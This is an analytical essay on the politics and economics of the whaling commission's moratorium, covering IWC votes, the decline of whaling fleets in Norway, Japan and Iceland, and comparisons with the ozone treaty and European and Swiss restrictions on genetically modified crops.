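The staff have some influence over this direction because they write the reports, raise money and look for partners, but governments make the decisions. At Hobart in 2026, the European Union proposed the resolutions on ship collisions, strandings and the fish-bladder trade, which kills dolphins and porpoises as bycatch, and the members adopted them. In Lima, the EU's spokesman stressed that the secretariat must be neutral, and its behaviour there was consistent with this. The commission's assistance fund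 helped delegates from Argentina and Uruguay, which sponsored the whale sanctuary, and from Morocco and Palau, which voted against it, to attend. It also helped delegates from the Dominican Republic.

The Scientific Committee is even harder to count among the ban's defenders, because its members designed a method for setting safe catch limits that gave governments a way to end the ban. They recommended it unanimously, but in 1993 the commission praised the work and declined to adopt it. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In his letter, which Morishita reproduces, he wrote that the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what a scientific committee is for if the commission treats its unanimous advice "with such contempt". The commission adopted the method the following year but has never used it.

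In 2024 Peter Bridgewater, a former chair of the commission, argued with colleagues in *Nature* that the commission was a "zombie" institution that had outlived its usefulness and should close. Delegates at Lima thought this absurd, and applauded when the acting chair, Nick Gales of Australia, said the commission had never been more relevant. Most of them had a professional interest in believing that. But the ban's zero catch limits exist only in the Schedule to the whaling convention, so if governments ended the convention along with the commission, the limits would lapse unless another treaty adopted them. People who value the ban therefore have a reason to defend the commission, whatever they think of its other work. This may be partly why anti-whaling groups give it money.

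The commission's lack of money may protect the ban more than its staff do. Ending the moratorium properly would require inspectors, observers and up-to-date whale counts. At Lima, Antigua and Barbuda wanted a task force just to plan for an end to the ban. Even that would have cost £97,000 in the short term, and opponents gave the tight budget as one of their reasons. OceanCare said the governments keen to revive whaling were unwilling to pay for supervising it. According to OceanCare's *IWC70*, Antigua and Barbuda tried and failed to block a budget increase at Hobart.

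### The votes since 2006

The ban's defenders have lost one important vote. At St Kitts in 2006, members voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". Whalewatch's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* blamed Denmark, whose vote "made the difference", though with a margin of one the same was true of every vote in favour. Some anti-whaling governments did not recognise Iceland's membership, and without Iceland the result would have been a tie.

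The declaration had no legal effect. With 65 governments voting, lifting the ban would have taken 49 votes, 16 more than the majority had. At the same meeting, members rejected a Japanese request to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year. Japan then organised a conference in Tokyo on "normalising" the commission, but only 35 governments came.

Japan tried again at Florianópolis, Brazil, in 2018, with a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and made it easier to change the rules. Members rejected it 41 to 27 and adopted a declaration reaffirming the importance of the moratorium. Japan announced its withdrawal that December. The Australian government's statement *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling* called the decision regrettable, even though it removed the ban's most important opponent from the commission.

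In 2024 the European Union proposed a resolution that supported the moratorium partly as a precaution against growing threats to whales from human activities. This was a broader reason than the one in 1982, which was that whale counts were uncertain. The resolution passed by 37 to 12, with 8 abstentions.

| Meeting | Proposal | Votes on the ban's side | Votes on the other side | Share on the ban's side |
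|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Kitts, 2006 | Declare the ban no longer necessary | 32 | 33 | 49% |
| Florianópolis, 2018 | Japan's package to allow some whaling | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Lima, 2024 | Support the ban and urge reporting of catches | 37 | 12 | 76% |

The ban's side looks much stronger in 2024 than in 2006 mainly because the other side lost 21 votes. The ban's side gained only five. Japan had left, and Iceland abstained. Delegates from several developing countries could not get visas for Peru in time, and the commission's chair, from Guinea, was among those who never arrived. Other countries had lost their voting rights because they owed fees. The three proposals also differed, so some governments may have opposed one without supporting the others. Peru and Colombia supported the aims of the 2024 resolution but abstained because it referred to a treaty on the law of the sea that they have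 not joined.

Hobart was a better test of strength because, Alberts reports, all 89 members attended. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a programme for the "sustainable use" of whales, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a joint appeal by campaign groups from July 2026, had already asked the government not to push for whaling again and publicised a poll in which 64 per cent of Antiguans took the groups' side. On the last day Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution, which OceanCare attributes to massive opposition from other members. A resolution needs only a simple majority, so the sponsors presumably expected to fall short even of that.

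### How both sides recruited members

Membership of the International Whaling Commission has grown about sixfold since 1946, while whaling has shrunk. Both supporters and opponents of whaling had a reason to recruit new members, because the smallest island state has the same vote as the United States.

The ban's supporters were the first to recruit countries to the International Whaling Commission. The 1982 proposal came from the Seychelles, which had no whaling fleet and had joined only three years earlier. As late as 2007, the British government published a brochure encouraging more countries to join and oppose whaling. Japan looked for allies among small states in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific, many of which receive its aid. In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australian television that Japan used aid and diplomacy to win support. His government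 then denied buying votes. The newcomers on both sides include landlocked countries. At the Lima meeting, Hungary spoke for the European Union and Laos voted with Norway.

The bloc opposing the ban has been fairly durable. Antigua and Barbuda, St Lucia and St Kitts and Nevis joined Japan, Norway and Iceland in a 2001 protest after the commission refused to readmit Iceland, reproduced in Scoop's *Members Question International IWC's Future* (2001). All three Caribbean governments voted against a European resolution supporting the ban in 2024, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*, and Norway was the only commercial whaling country that did. But some governments have changed sides. St Lucia supported the moratorium in 1982, and Panama, which signed the 2001 protest, co-sponsored the 2024 resolution.

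St Lucia's switch is some of the best evidence that the whaling ban created opponents as well as defenders. The country had no commercial whalers to protect, and it supported the ban when it passed. By switching, it may have gained Japanese aid, as critics think, or a precedent for national control over fishing. Togo's delegate defended the right of sovereign nations to choose their own food. Recruitment of countries began before 1982, so the ban did not start it, but the ban kept votes valuable for decades after most members had stopped whaling.

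The bloc has also learned to obstruct votes. In 2022 several of its governments walked out to leave too few members for a valid vote on the South Atlantic sanctuary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 2024 Gales, as acting chair, counted attendance only once, at the start of the session, to prevent a repeat. The sanctuary proposal then fell one vote short, with 40 in favour and 14 against. It failed again at Hobart. Each side can block the other, which suits the ban's defenders.

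European governments could maintain the stalemate alone. Twenty-four EU countries belong to the International Whaling Commission, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) would give them a common position for three meetings in a row. Together they could block repeal even if every member of the whaling commission voted and Denmark, which also represents Greenland's whalers, took the other side again.

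These governments gain very little money from the ban. Morishita thinks they keep it because opposing whaling is popular with their voters and they lose nothing by doing so, while a compromise would bring criticism at home over a subject that ranks low in their foreign policy. He is a partisan, but his explanation doesn't depend on governments having a hidden interest, and it fits the votes better than his charge about fundraising. It also implies that the ban's most important defenders have never had to give up much for it.

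## Did the ban destroy the whaling industry?

Norway is the best place to test this, because the ban stopped its whalers for only a few years. Norway's objection to the ban exempted it from the zero catch limits, but its government still stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season while scientists worked on better estimates of whale numbers. The government allowed commercial whaling again in 1993, yet the fleet kept shrinking, which suggests that the ban was not the main thing keeping the industry small.

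### Norway's fleet since 1949

Norwegian whalers hunt minke whales from fishing boats, mostly off the northern coast. Brunvoll, in *Statistical glance at small-whale catching*, gives about 350 boats for 1949, about 50 just before whaling stopped and 33 for 2001. Norway's fisheries directorate counted 19 in 2011, as AFP reported in *Oslo voices concern over shrinking number of whalers* (2012). In 2024, 11 went out, according to High North News' *Increased Norwegian Quota for the Minke Whale* (2025). ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota* (2026) gives 10 for 2025, when whalers caught 429 whales out of a quota of 1,406. The government carried over unused quota from earlier years and set a limit of 1,641 for 2026, but whalers caught 418 that season, according to Ekolist.cz's *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026).

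Of the 340 boats that left the hunt between 1949 and 2025, 300 left before the stop. But the fleet was unusually large in 1949. Statistics Norway's official table, *Småhvalfangsten*, lists 268 boats in 1946 and only 198 in 1950. Nearly four-fifths of the decline came before the stop even when counted from 1950.

The fall in the number of boats also exaggerates how far the industry has shrunk. *Last of the Viking Whalers* (Smith 2013) reports that 192 boats caught 4,741 minke whales in 1958, while 350 boats had caught fewer in 1949. Between 2001 and 2025, the fleet shrank by more than two-thirds, but the catch fell by only about a fifth because the average boat's catch rose from 17 whales to 43.

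Smith adds that the fleet had dropped by nearly half by 1973, nine years before the whaling commission voted for the ban. If that means about 100 boats, the fleet was shrinking by 4.3 per cent a year. The table compares the real fleet with one that went on shrinking at the same rate:

| Year | Boats if the 1958–1973 trend had continued | Actual boats | Whales caught | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
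| 1987 | 54 | about 50 | – | – |
| 2001 | 30 | 33 | 550 | 549 |
| 2011 | 19 | 19 | 533 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 415 | 1,157 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 | 429 | 1,406 |

The data are too rough for such a close match to mean much. If the 1973 fleet was 105 boats, the trend gives 13 for 2025, and the actual fleet fluctuated, with 23 boats in 2014 and nine in 2023. Still, the series shows no apparent break around 1987. The ban could have had an effect that isn't visible in these numbers, if the earlier causes of decline were fading by the 1980s and the ban replaced them. But the ban isn't needed to explain the size of Norway's fleet today.

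Restrictions account for more of the decline when it is measured by the value of the catch. Whalers earned NOK 45 million in 1983 but only about 20 million in the last two years before the stop, according to Brunvoll. This fall came after the 1982 vote, and in 1985 the commission classified the whalers' main stock as protected. Some of the boats that left before 1987, while the hunt was still open, may therefore have done so because of the commission's decisions.

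### Other explanations for the decline

Norway's whaling fleet shrank throughout the period from 1996 to 2019, but a shortage of whales doesn't explain the decline. The minke stock was stable over those years, according to *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026*, from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet. Overhunting did more damage in Japan. Isao Kondo, a former manager of Japanese whaling stations, wrote in a 2001 memoir that the industry had been too optimistic about whale numbers and that American opponents of whaling had probably estimated them better. Usuda (2021), who quotes the memoir in *The Enigma of Japanese Whaling Policy*, says Kondo delayed publishing it for fear of hurting former colleagues.

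Substitutes for whale oil mattered most to the big Antarctic fleets. Makers of soap, margarine and lubricants could use vegetable and mineral oils instead, so there was much less reason to send factory ships so far south. But Norway's coastal whalers depended on meat. In 1949, meat for human consumption made up 89 per cent of the value of their catch, and blubber about a tenth.

Weak demand for that meat fits the Norwegian figures best. In 2001 whalers filled their quota, so the quota was probably limiting them. The government then more than doubled it, and they caught fewer whales. Individual limits were not the reason, because each participating boat can catch as many as it is able to within the national total (Fiskeridirektoratet's *Høring*). Ulf Ellingsen, whose family firm has bought whale meat since 1947, said in 2014 that whalers could easily take the whole quota if there were a market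 for the meat (newsinenglish.no's *Whaling season makes waves*). In a 2024 poll by NOAH, a Norwegian animal rights group, 1 per cent of people said they regularly ate whale. At least one whaling company sells the meat as dog food, according to Inside Climate News' *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling*, which also cites the poll.

Prices can help distinguish weak demand from restricted supply. If a ban makes meat scarce while people still want it, the price should rise, whereas a loss of interest should lower both the price and the catch. Norwegian whalers earned about NOK 27 million in 2001, or 49,000 kroner a whale. High North News gives a more recent range of NOK 21 to 28 million a year, which works out to between 41,000 and 67,000 kroner a whale for catches of 415 to 507. Norwegian consumer prices have risen by well over half since 2001, so whalers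 now earn less per whale in real terms, even though they catch fewer.

In Japan, the moratorium restricted the supply of whale meat and the price went up, but this came after a long fall in demand. Kazuo Yamamura, head of the Japan Whaling Association, wrote that the industry had known its business was in decline, and that things changed when the moratorium made the meat scarcer and more expensive. According to The Diplomat, Japanese people had been eating less whale since the early 1960s, when other meats became affordable. In 1972 the Sankei newspaper telephoned 1,000 people to ask how important whale was in their diet, and fewer than 7 per cent called it vital.

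Norwegian whalers gave other reasons for missing their quota in 2011, such as fuel costs, bad weather, distant hunting grounds and full processing plants. The full plants may themselves reflect weak demand, since a processor with eager customers would have reason to expand. Whalers also struggled to find recruits. Smith describes young people leaving the Lofoten Islands, the centre of Norwegian whaling, for salaried jobs in the cities or the oil industry. Cod fishing on the islands also lacked recruits, and large seafood companies were buying up the quotas of retiring cod fishermen. Part of whaling's decline may therefore reflect a general decline of small family boats.

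Closed export markets did some harm to the industry, and the ban's role in that harm is harder to separate from other causes. Norway prohibited exports of whale products for years, and CITES, an international treaty on trade in endangered species, still restricts them. Norway began to license exports in 2001, and about a third of the meat now goes to Japan. Yet 23 of the 33 boats have left the hunt since exports reopened. Better access to the Japanese market might have kept a few of them in the hunt.

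A yearly series of boats, quotas, catches and prices from 1958 to 1987 would settle much of this. If boats left while whalers were failing to fill their quotas, the cause was the market. If boats left after quota cuts and the price of meat rose, the cause was the restrictions. Comparing whaling boats with other small fishing boats from the same harbours would show how much of the decline was specific to whaling. Sales figures from before and after the stop would also help, because customers who went five summers without Norwegian whale meat may have lost the habit of buying it.

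### How Japan kept a fleet

Before the ban, Japan had three kinds of whaling. Factory ships worked in the Antarctic with smaller catcher boats, large coastal vessels hunted big whales nearer home, and small family companies hunted minke and other small whales from a few coastal towns. According to Holm (2019), in *After Withdrawal from the IWC*, overhunting and poor demand had already weakened the large coastal business before it closed in 1987, and the government compensated the fishing companies that owned it.

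The Antarctic fleet survived by using the convention's exemption for research. A new company, Kyodo Senpaku, took over the work and caught whales for the Institute of Cetacean Research, a semi-private body linked to the government's Fisheries Agency. Kyodo Senpaku had about 200 employees, three catcher boats and a factory ship. The official aim was to collect data on whale stocks that would persuade the commission to lift the moratorium. The commission's rules allowed the sale of the meat, so opponents called the programme disguised commercial whaling.

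Japan may have planned to start research whaling before it accepted the ban. The United States had threatened to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing grounds, and according to most accounts, this is why Japan withdrew its objection to the zero catch limits. But Kazuo Shima, a former Japanese commissioner whom Usuda quotes, wrote that the threat had lost its force because American fish stocks were declining, and that Japan's real reason was to start research whaling. As a former official, Shima had some reason to present a concession as a plan. Either way, the Antarctic fleet went almost directly from commercial hunting to research.

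Sales of whale meat did not cover the cost of whaling. The Diplomat puts government subsidies at about $400 million between 1988 and 2013, or roughly $15 million a year. Atsushi Ishii, a Japanese researcher interviewed in World Politics Review's *International and Domestic Opinion Turning Against Japanese Whaling*, gave a lower figure of $5 million in subsidies plus $20–30 million in interest-free loans each year. He said that whaling employed fewer than 250 people and that the average Japanese person ate less than 40 grams of whale a year. If the higher subsidy figure and Ishii's job figure are about right, the government paid around $60,000 a year for each job.

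The small coastal companies did worse, and they are the clearest case of the ban itself causing damage. They had been catching about 300 minke whales a year, and the species was not considered endangered. After 1987 they had to rely on hunting Baird's beaked whales and pilot whales, which the commission does not regulate. Japan repeatedly asked the commission for an emergency minke quota for these towns and never got one. In 2002 the government hired the coastal crews to catch 100 minke whales a year for research. At one company in Ayukawa, a town on the north-east coast, that work eventually provided about 40 per cent of income.

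Antarctic whaling remained the government's priority. After the 2011 tsunami destroyed Ayukawa's whaling station, journalists found that 2.28 billion yen of reconstruction money reserved for whaling would go towards protecting the Antarctic fleet from activists. The government denied diverting relief money to the hunt. The Ayukawa company rebuilt its station with its own funds.

When Japan left the commission in 2019, it also gave up Antarctic whaling, and its whalers now hunt only in Japanese waters. Kyodo Senpaku lost its research contracts but stayed in business. It said it would try to crowdfund $56.4 million for a new factory ship instead of relying on the government. The ship, the Kangei Maru, entered service in 2024. It is 113 metres long and can store 450 tonnes of meat, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026). In August 2026 the company sent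 it to Fukuoka to encourage people there to eat more whale.

### Who wanted Japanese whaling to continue?

In *Beached Whales* (2004), the political scientist Keiko Hirata found that Japan's whaling industry was too small to influence government policy. That seems right, since it had only a few hundred workers, few people bought its product, and it had little to offer politicians. But Japan defended whaling for thirty years even though this somewhat hurt its reputation, so somebody with more influence must have wanted it.

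In a 2009 book, Jun Morikawa argued that officials defended Japan's whaling industry. He described a triangle of bureaucrats, the whaling and fishing industry, and members of parliament with links to fishing. According to a review of the book in The Japan Times, the bureaucrats get budgets, discretion over how to spend them, and above all comfortable posts after they retire. The agriculture and fisheries ministry cultivates a whaling lobby in parliament, which then votes for the money. On this account, such a small industry could keep its support because the ministry has been lobbying for it.

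Kunio Yonezawa's career fits Morikawa's description well. He represented Japan at the whaling commission, left the Fisheries Agency for Nihon Suisan, a fishing company descended from one of Japan's first industrial whaling firms, and became its vice-president. He then founded the Global Guardian Trust, which argued at Lima for lifting the ban. His career doesn't prove that officials kept whaling going to create jobs for themselves. The industry already depended on subsidies before the moratorium, which gave the ministry a new reason to pay them.

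Morikawa's account does not easily explain the withdrawal in 2019. Antarctic whaling received most of the public money, so officials who cared mainly about budgets should have fought to keep it. Holm thinks that the government was glad to be rid of the expense and the foreign criticism, and that elected politicians had their own reasons. Toshihiro Nikai, then secretary-general of the ruling party, represented the district that includes the whaling town of Taiji and had made the return of commercial whaling a personal cause. Taiji had only six whalers left, so their votes can hardly have been his motive. Ishii's explanation is that many Japanese people are "anti-anti-whaling", meaning that they rarely eat whale but dislike foreigners telling them to stop, and a politician can appeal to that feeling even when few whalers remain.

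Hirata's and Morikawa's accounts are broadly compatible. The industry had too little power to set policy, but it survived because more powerful officials and politicians found it useful.

The ban had also created an organisation with mixed interests. The Institute of Cetacean Research existed to help end the moratorium, but its whaling programme depended on the moratorium, because a country that can hunt commercially needs a scientific exemption much less. There is no evidence that the institute worked against lifting the ban, but its interests differed from those of the whalers. The head of one coastal company told Holm that research whaling had only ever been a temporary way to keep the small firms alive, and that its schedule interfered with their own hunting.

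### Iceland's last whaling company

Iceland has one whaling company left, Hvalur, which hunts fin whales. It operates two catcher boats and employs about 150 people in a season that runs from June to late September, according to Gronholt-Pedersen (2026) in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*. The catch table in the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus* shows fin whale catches in only nine of the twenty seasons from 2006 to 2025, and none in 2024 or 2025. Hvalur resumed hunting in June 2026 and had caught 85 whales by mid-September, out of a quota of 150.

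Whaling is still legal in Iceland. An interim government issued licences in December 2024 that run until 2029 (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*). The present government has a majority in parliament, and its bill to ban whaling is due in February 2027. Kristján Loftsson, who runs Hvalur, expects to survive the bill because earlier ones came to nothing, including one from October 2023. In a poll published in June 2026, 41 per cent of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

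### Ships, skills and political support

The ban caused only part of the decline in whaling fleets. Norway's fleet would probably be about as small without it. Japan's large coastal fleet disappeared as the ban took effect, but it was already failing, and compensation gave its owners a reason to leave at once. Japan's Antarctic fleet lasted because the state kept hiring it. In Iceland, the whaling company Hvalur has repeatedly skipped seasons without giving up its boats, which shows that an owner who expects to hunt again may keep boats idle for years. A Norwegian owner has even less reason to scrap a boat, because it can also catch fish.

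Skills suffered more, at least in Japan. In Abashiri, on the northern island of Hokkaido, most whalers gave up the work in 1988. Two companies there stayed in business without their own crews or boats, hiring whalers from Taiji and Ayukawa when they hunted. By 2019 about 40 people nationwide worked in coastal whaling, including the crews on land, and many were past retirement age. The towns preserved their tacit knowledge by sharing crews, but they had too few people to expand. One former whaler in Abashiri could not see how the town would start whaling again without equipment, boats or young people willing to do the job.

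Norway lost skilled people too, but the ban explains much less of the loss, because whalers there have been free to hunt and train successors since 1993. In 2012 the authorities urged the industry to find new recruits. Two years later, Norwegian television showed a documentary about Dina Olavsen, a fourteen-year-old from a whaling family in Lofoten who spoke with pride about the hunt. She had other plans and did not want to be a whaler herself, which she said had nothing to do with the hostile comments she had received.

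Political support has had little to do with the industry's size. Greenpeace's director in Norway said in 2014 that whaling there employed fewer than 100 people full-time, and the fleet has halved since then. Yet the government kept raising the quota, and in November 2026 the fisheries minister said there were no plans to end the hunt (Kehayova 2026, *Hvorfor fortsetter Norge å fange hval?*). A Norwegian minister risks very little by supporting whalers, and Ellingsen complained that every fisheries minister promised new export markets but none delivered them. In Japan, a ministry paid for the whalers' ships and defended the whalers abroad. In Iceland, Hvalur employs more people in season than the whole Norwegian industry did in 2014, but the government now wants to shut the company down.

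## When do competing industries defend a ban?

Whale-watching companies gained little from the whaling ban and did little to keep it. Chemical companies did far more for the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and organic farmers and sellers of "GMO-free" food have worked hard to keep Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. Judging by these two cases, businesses defend a ban strongly when they have a substitute ready to sell, when they can charge more for it because of the ban rather than customers' taste, and when they can influence a government.

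### How DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the case for controls. In 1980 producers and users founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose new rules. Around the same time, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them unless a rule required it.

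The Alliance changed its position in September 1986 and accepted a limit on the worldwide growth of CFC production. DuPont said the same year that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created the demand. An international limit suited American producers better than a national one, which would have left their foreign competitors free to expand. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

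DuPont still opposed a complete ban, and in early March 1988 it told three US senators that the science did not justify one. Later that month a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could afford to, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to January 1996.

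Historians disagree about DuPont's motive. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with expensive products that few competitors could make. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), finds no sign that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes, and thinks most of the progress on them came after the treaty created a market. The dates fit Parson's account of 1987 better, since DuPont then wanted only modest limits. But once it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on new plants, it needed the ban to hold. In the 1990s, when smugglers were bringing cheap CFCs into the United States, makers of the substitutes pressed the government to stop them.

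The later decision to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) gives clearer evidence. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. By the 2010s Chinese factories were selling them cheaply, while Honeywell and DuPont held patents on newer refrigerants that warm the climate much less. American producers supported the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added cuts in HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. They also lobbied Congress for a law to apply the cuts in the United States, which it passed in 2020. This time the newer refrigerants existed before the decision, and few customers would have paid more for them without a rule.

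In both rounds, the companies that made the restricted chemicals were largely the same ones that made the substitutes. This is unusual, and it made the ozone treaty much easier to keep than the whaling ban. Whaling companies had no substitute for whale meat to sell, and they couldn't use their crews and ships to make one.

### What the fund and the secretariat added

The treaty's secretariat, the Ozone Secretariat, is a small office in Nairobi that prepares meetings and collects each country's figures. A separate body, the Multilateral Fund, pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. Governments created it in 1990, largely because China and India would not join a treaty that made refrigeration more expensive for them. Industrial countries have contributed more than $4 billion to the fund.

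Some of that money bought out producers. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories. The fund also helps pay for ozone offices in more than 140 governments. The officials in these offices meet two parts of the test for a defender created by a ban, because their posts did not exist before the ban and they earn a living from it. Their influence on later decisions is harder to show. Without the Kigali Amendment, the fund's own work would have shrunk as the phase-outs finished. The amendment gave it decades more work, but governments had a good climate reason to adopt it anyway.

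The fund probably protected the treaty more by removing opponents than by creating defenders. The treaty's rules also helped. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a producer whose government stayed out would lose its export markets. Members can also speed up the cuts in a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, and no government can opt out by objecting, which is how Norway avoided the whaling ban.

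### Methyl bromide and its exemptions

Strawberry and tomato growers used to inject methyl bromide, another ozone-destroying gas, into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and fungi. Industrial countries agreed to end most uses by 2005. But a government could ask for a "critical use" exemption if its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market.

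For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that American negotiators put the competitiveness of California's strawberry growers first. The growers were a small group with a lot at stake, much as in Mancur Olson's theory, and they had a strong argument under the exemption rule because they had no good substitute.

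Other companies sold fumigants, but none worked as well as methyl bromide everywhere, and California capped the use of one of the main ones. Methyl iodide was a closer substitute. It won federal approval in 2007, but farmworkers and environmental groups fought it because it is toxic, and its maker withdrew it from the American market in 2012. So no rival could promise the government that farmers would manage without methyl bromide. Growers adapted slowly, and American exemptions were down to about 235 tonnes by 2016. The phase-out still doesn't cover fumigating export cargo to kill pests.

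### Europe's halt on modified crops

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops began without a legal ban. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. They then held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where national governments vote on EU decisions, and 26 were enough to block an approval. Because a new crop needed a positive decision, they could keep it out by blocking the vote.

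The EU resumed approving genetically modified crops for import in 2004, but its farmers still rarely grow them. Modified maize covers less than 1 per cent of maize land in the EU, mostly in Spain, compared with more than 90 per cent in the United States.

Research shrank during the halt. Karine Lheureux and colleagues found in a 2003 review for the EU's Joint Research Centre that applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. BASF, a German chemical company, spent more than a decade seeking approval for a potato genetically modified to produce industrial starch, and got it in 2010. In January 2012 the company announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina and stop developing crops solely for the European market. It said that consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe did not accept the technology. BASF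 presumably also had commercial reasons to move, since most of the world's modified crops grow in the Americas.

### Did pesticide makers want the restrictions?

A crop that makes its own insecticide reduces a farmer's need to buy one. European chemical companies sold many of the pesticides that such crops would replace, while American companies led in the crops themselves. Graff, Hochman and Zilberman therefore argued in *The Political Economy of Agricultural Biotechnology Policies* (2009) that consumers' fears were only part of the explanation for Europe's rules on such crops. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues reported in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015) that around 2000, sales of farm chemicals had fallen by 10 per cent as farmers spent the money on pest-resistant seeds instead. European governments may also have cared about pesticide exports.

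Wesseler, an agricultural economist, likewise counts the chemical industry among the losers from insect-resistant crops and the owners of the seed patents among the winners. But these were often the same companies. BASF sold far more pesticide than seed, yet it spent years trying to get its modified potato approved. Novartis of Switzerland and AgrEvo of Germany, which sold pesticides across Europe in 1998, also owned modified crops and wanted to sell them. Other modified crops tolerate a particular weedkiller and so increase its sales. A pesticide maker could therefore gain or lose from the technology, depending on which crops it owned.

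The 2009 argument also relies on what companies stood to gain as evidence of what they wanted. It includes no example of a chemical company asking a government to keep the halt in place, or of a minister giving the protection of pesticide sales as a reason for it, either of which would be better evidence.

The evidence for public opposition as a cause is more direct. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Campaign groups made the crops a priority, and supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients from their own brands. In a paper reported by Just Food, the political scientists Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel also named public resistance and the strength of campaign groups as causes of Europe's stricter rules. Zilberman and his co-authors themselves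 include environmental groups and the technology's foreign origin in their 2015 explanation.

The pesticide makers' interest probably made them less determined to fight the restrictions. BASF could leave the European seed market and go on selling chemicals to European farmers. But this does not show that such companies kept the restrictions in place.

### What a "GMO-free" label earns

The organic and "GMO-free" sectors are more open about their interest in a ban. Organic rules forbid modified crops, and EU organic sales more than doubled between 2010 and 2020. But they also more than doubled in the United States, where most maize and soya was modified. Buyers' taste therefore explains most of the growth. A ban may even weaken the label, because shoppers have less reason to pay extra for unmodified food when nothing else is on sale.

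The German label *Ohne Gentechnik* ("without genetic engineering") is an example. It appears mostly on milk, eggs and meat from animals raised without genetically modified feed. EU law permits modified feed and does not require a label on products from animals that eat it, so a dairy can charge more for milk if it proves that its cows were not given such feed. If the EU banned modified feed, every dairy could make the same claim, and the label would no longer distinguish one dairy's milk from another's.

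Businesses that label their food as unmodified gain more from rules that keep modified crops separate and traceable. Without such rules, a miller who promises unmodified flour has to test deliveries, pay for separate storage and bear the loss if pollen or seed gets mixed in. A ban on growing modified crops removes most of this work for local produce. These businesses may therefore defend a ban because it saves them money, even if they could charge higher prices without it.

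### Switzerland's five extensions

Switzerland is a good test of a ban with a fixed end date. In November 2005 its voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030, by which time it would have lasted twenty-five years, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the government's biosafety advisers, the SECB. Field trials and imports of modified food have remained legal throughout.

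| Extension agreed | Who asked for it | Reason or occasion | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Government | Time for research | November 2013 |
| 2012–13 | Members of parliament | Part of a four-year farm policy | End of 2017 |
| 2017 | Government | Time to plan separate growing zones | End of 2021 |
| 2021 | Government | Open questions, including gene editing | End of 2025 |
| 2025 | Parliamentary committee, then government | Time for a law on new techniques | End of 2030 |

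In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council asked to extend the ban on genetically modified crops by three years so that scientists could finish their work. The national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the crops, and only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament extended the ban anyway. The Council then proposed to group modified crops in designated areas. According to *Legal bases and requirements*, from the federal environment office (FOEN), the Council would draw up the necessary rules if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. Parliament extended the ban again but rejected the designated areas.

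The lower house backed the ban by wide margins. In 2021 it voted 144 to 27, with 19 abstentions, to extend the ban and refused to exempt gene-edited plants, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. In March 2025 it voted 153 to 42 for another extension, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). Leaving out abstentions, 84 and then 78 per cent voted in favour, which would have met even the whaling commission's three-quarters rule. The committee behind the 2025 bill had wanted only two more years, but the government persuaded it to accept five.

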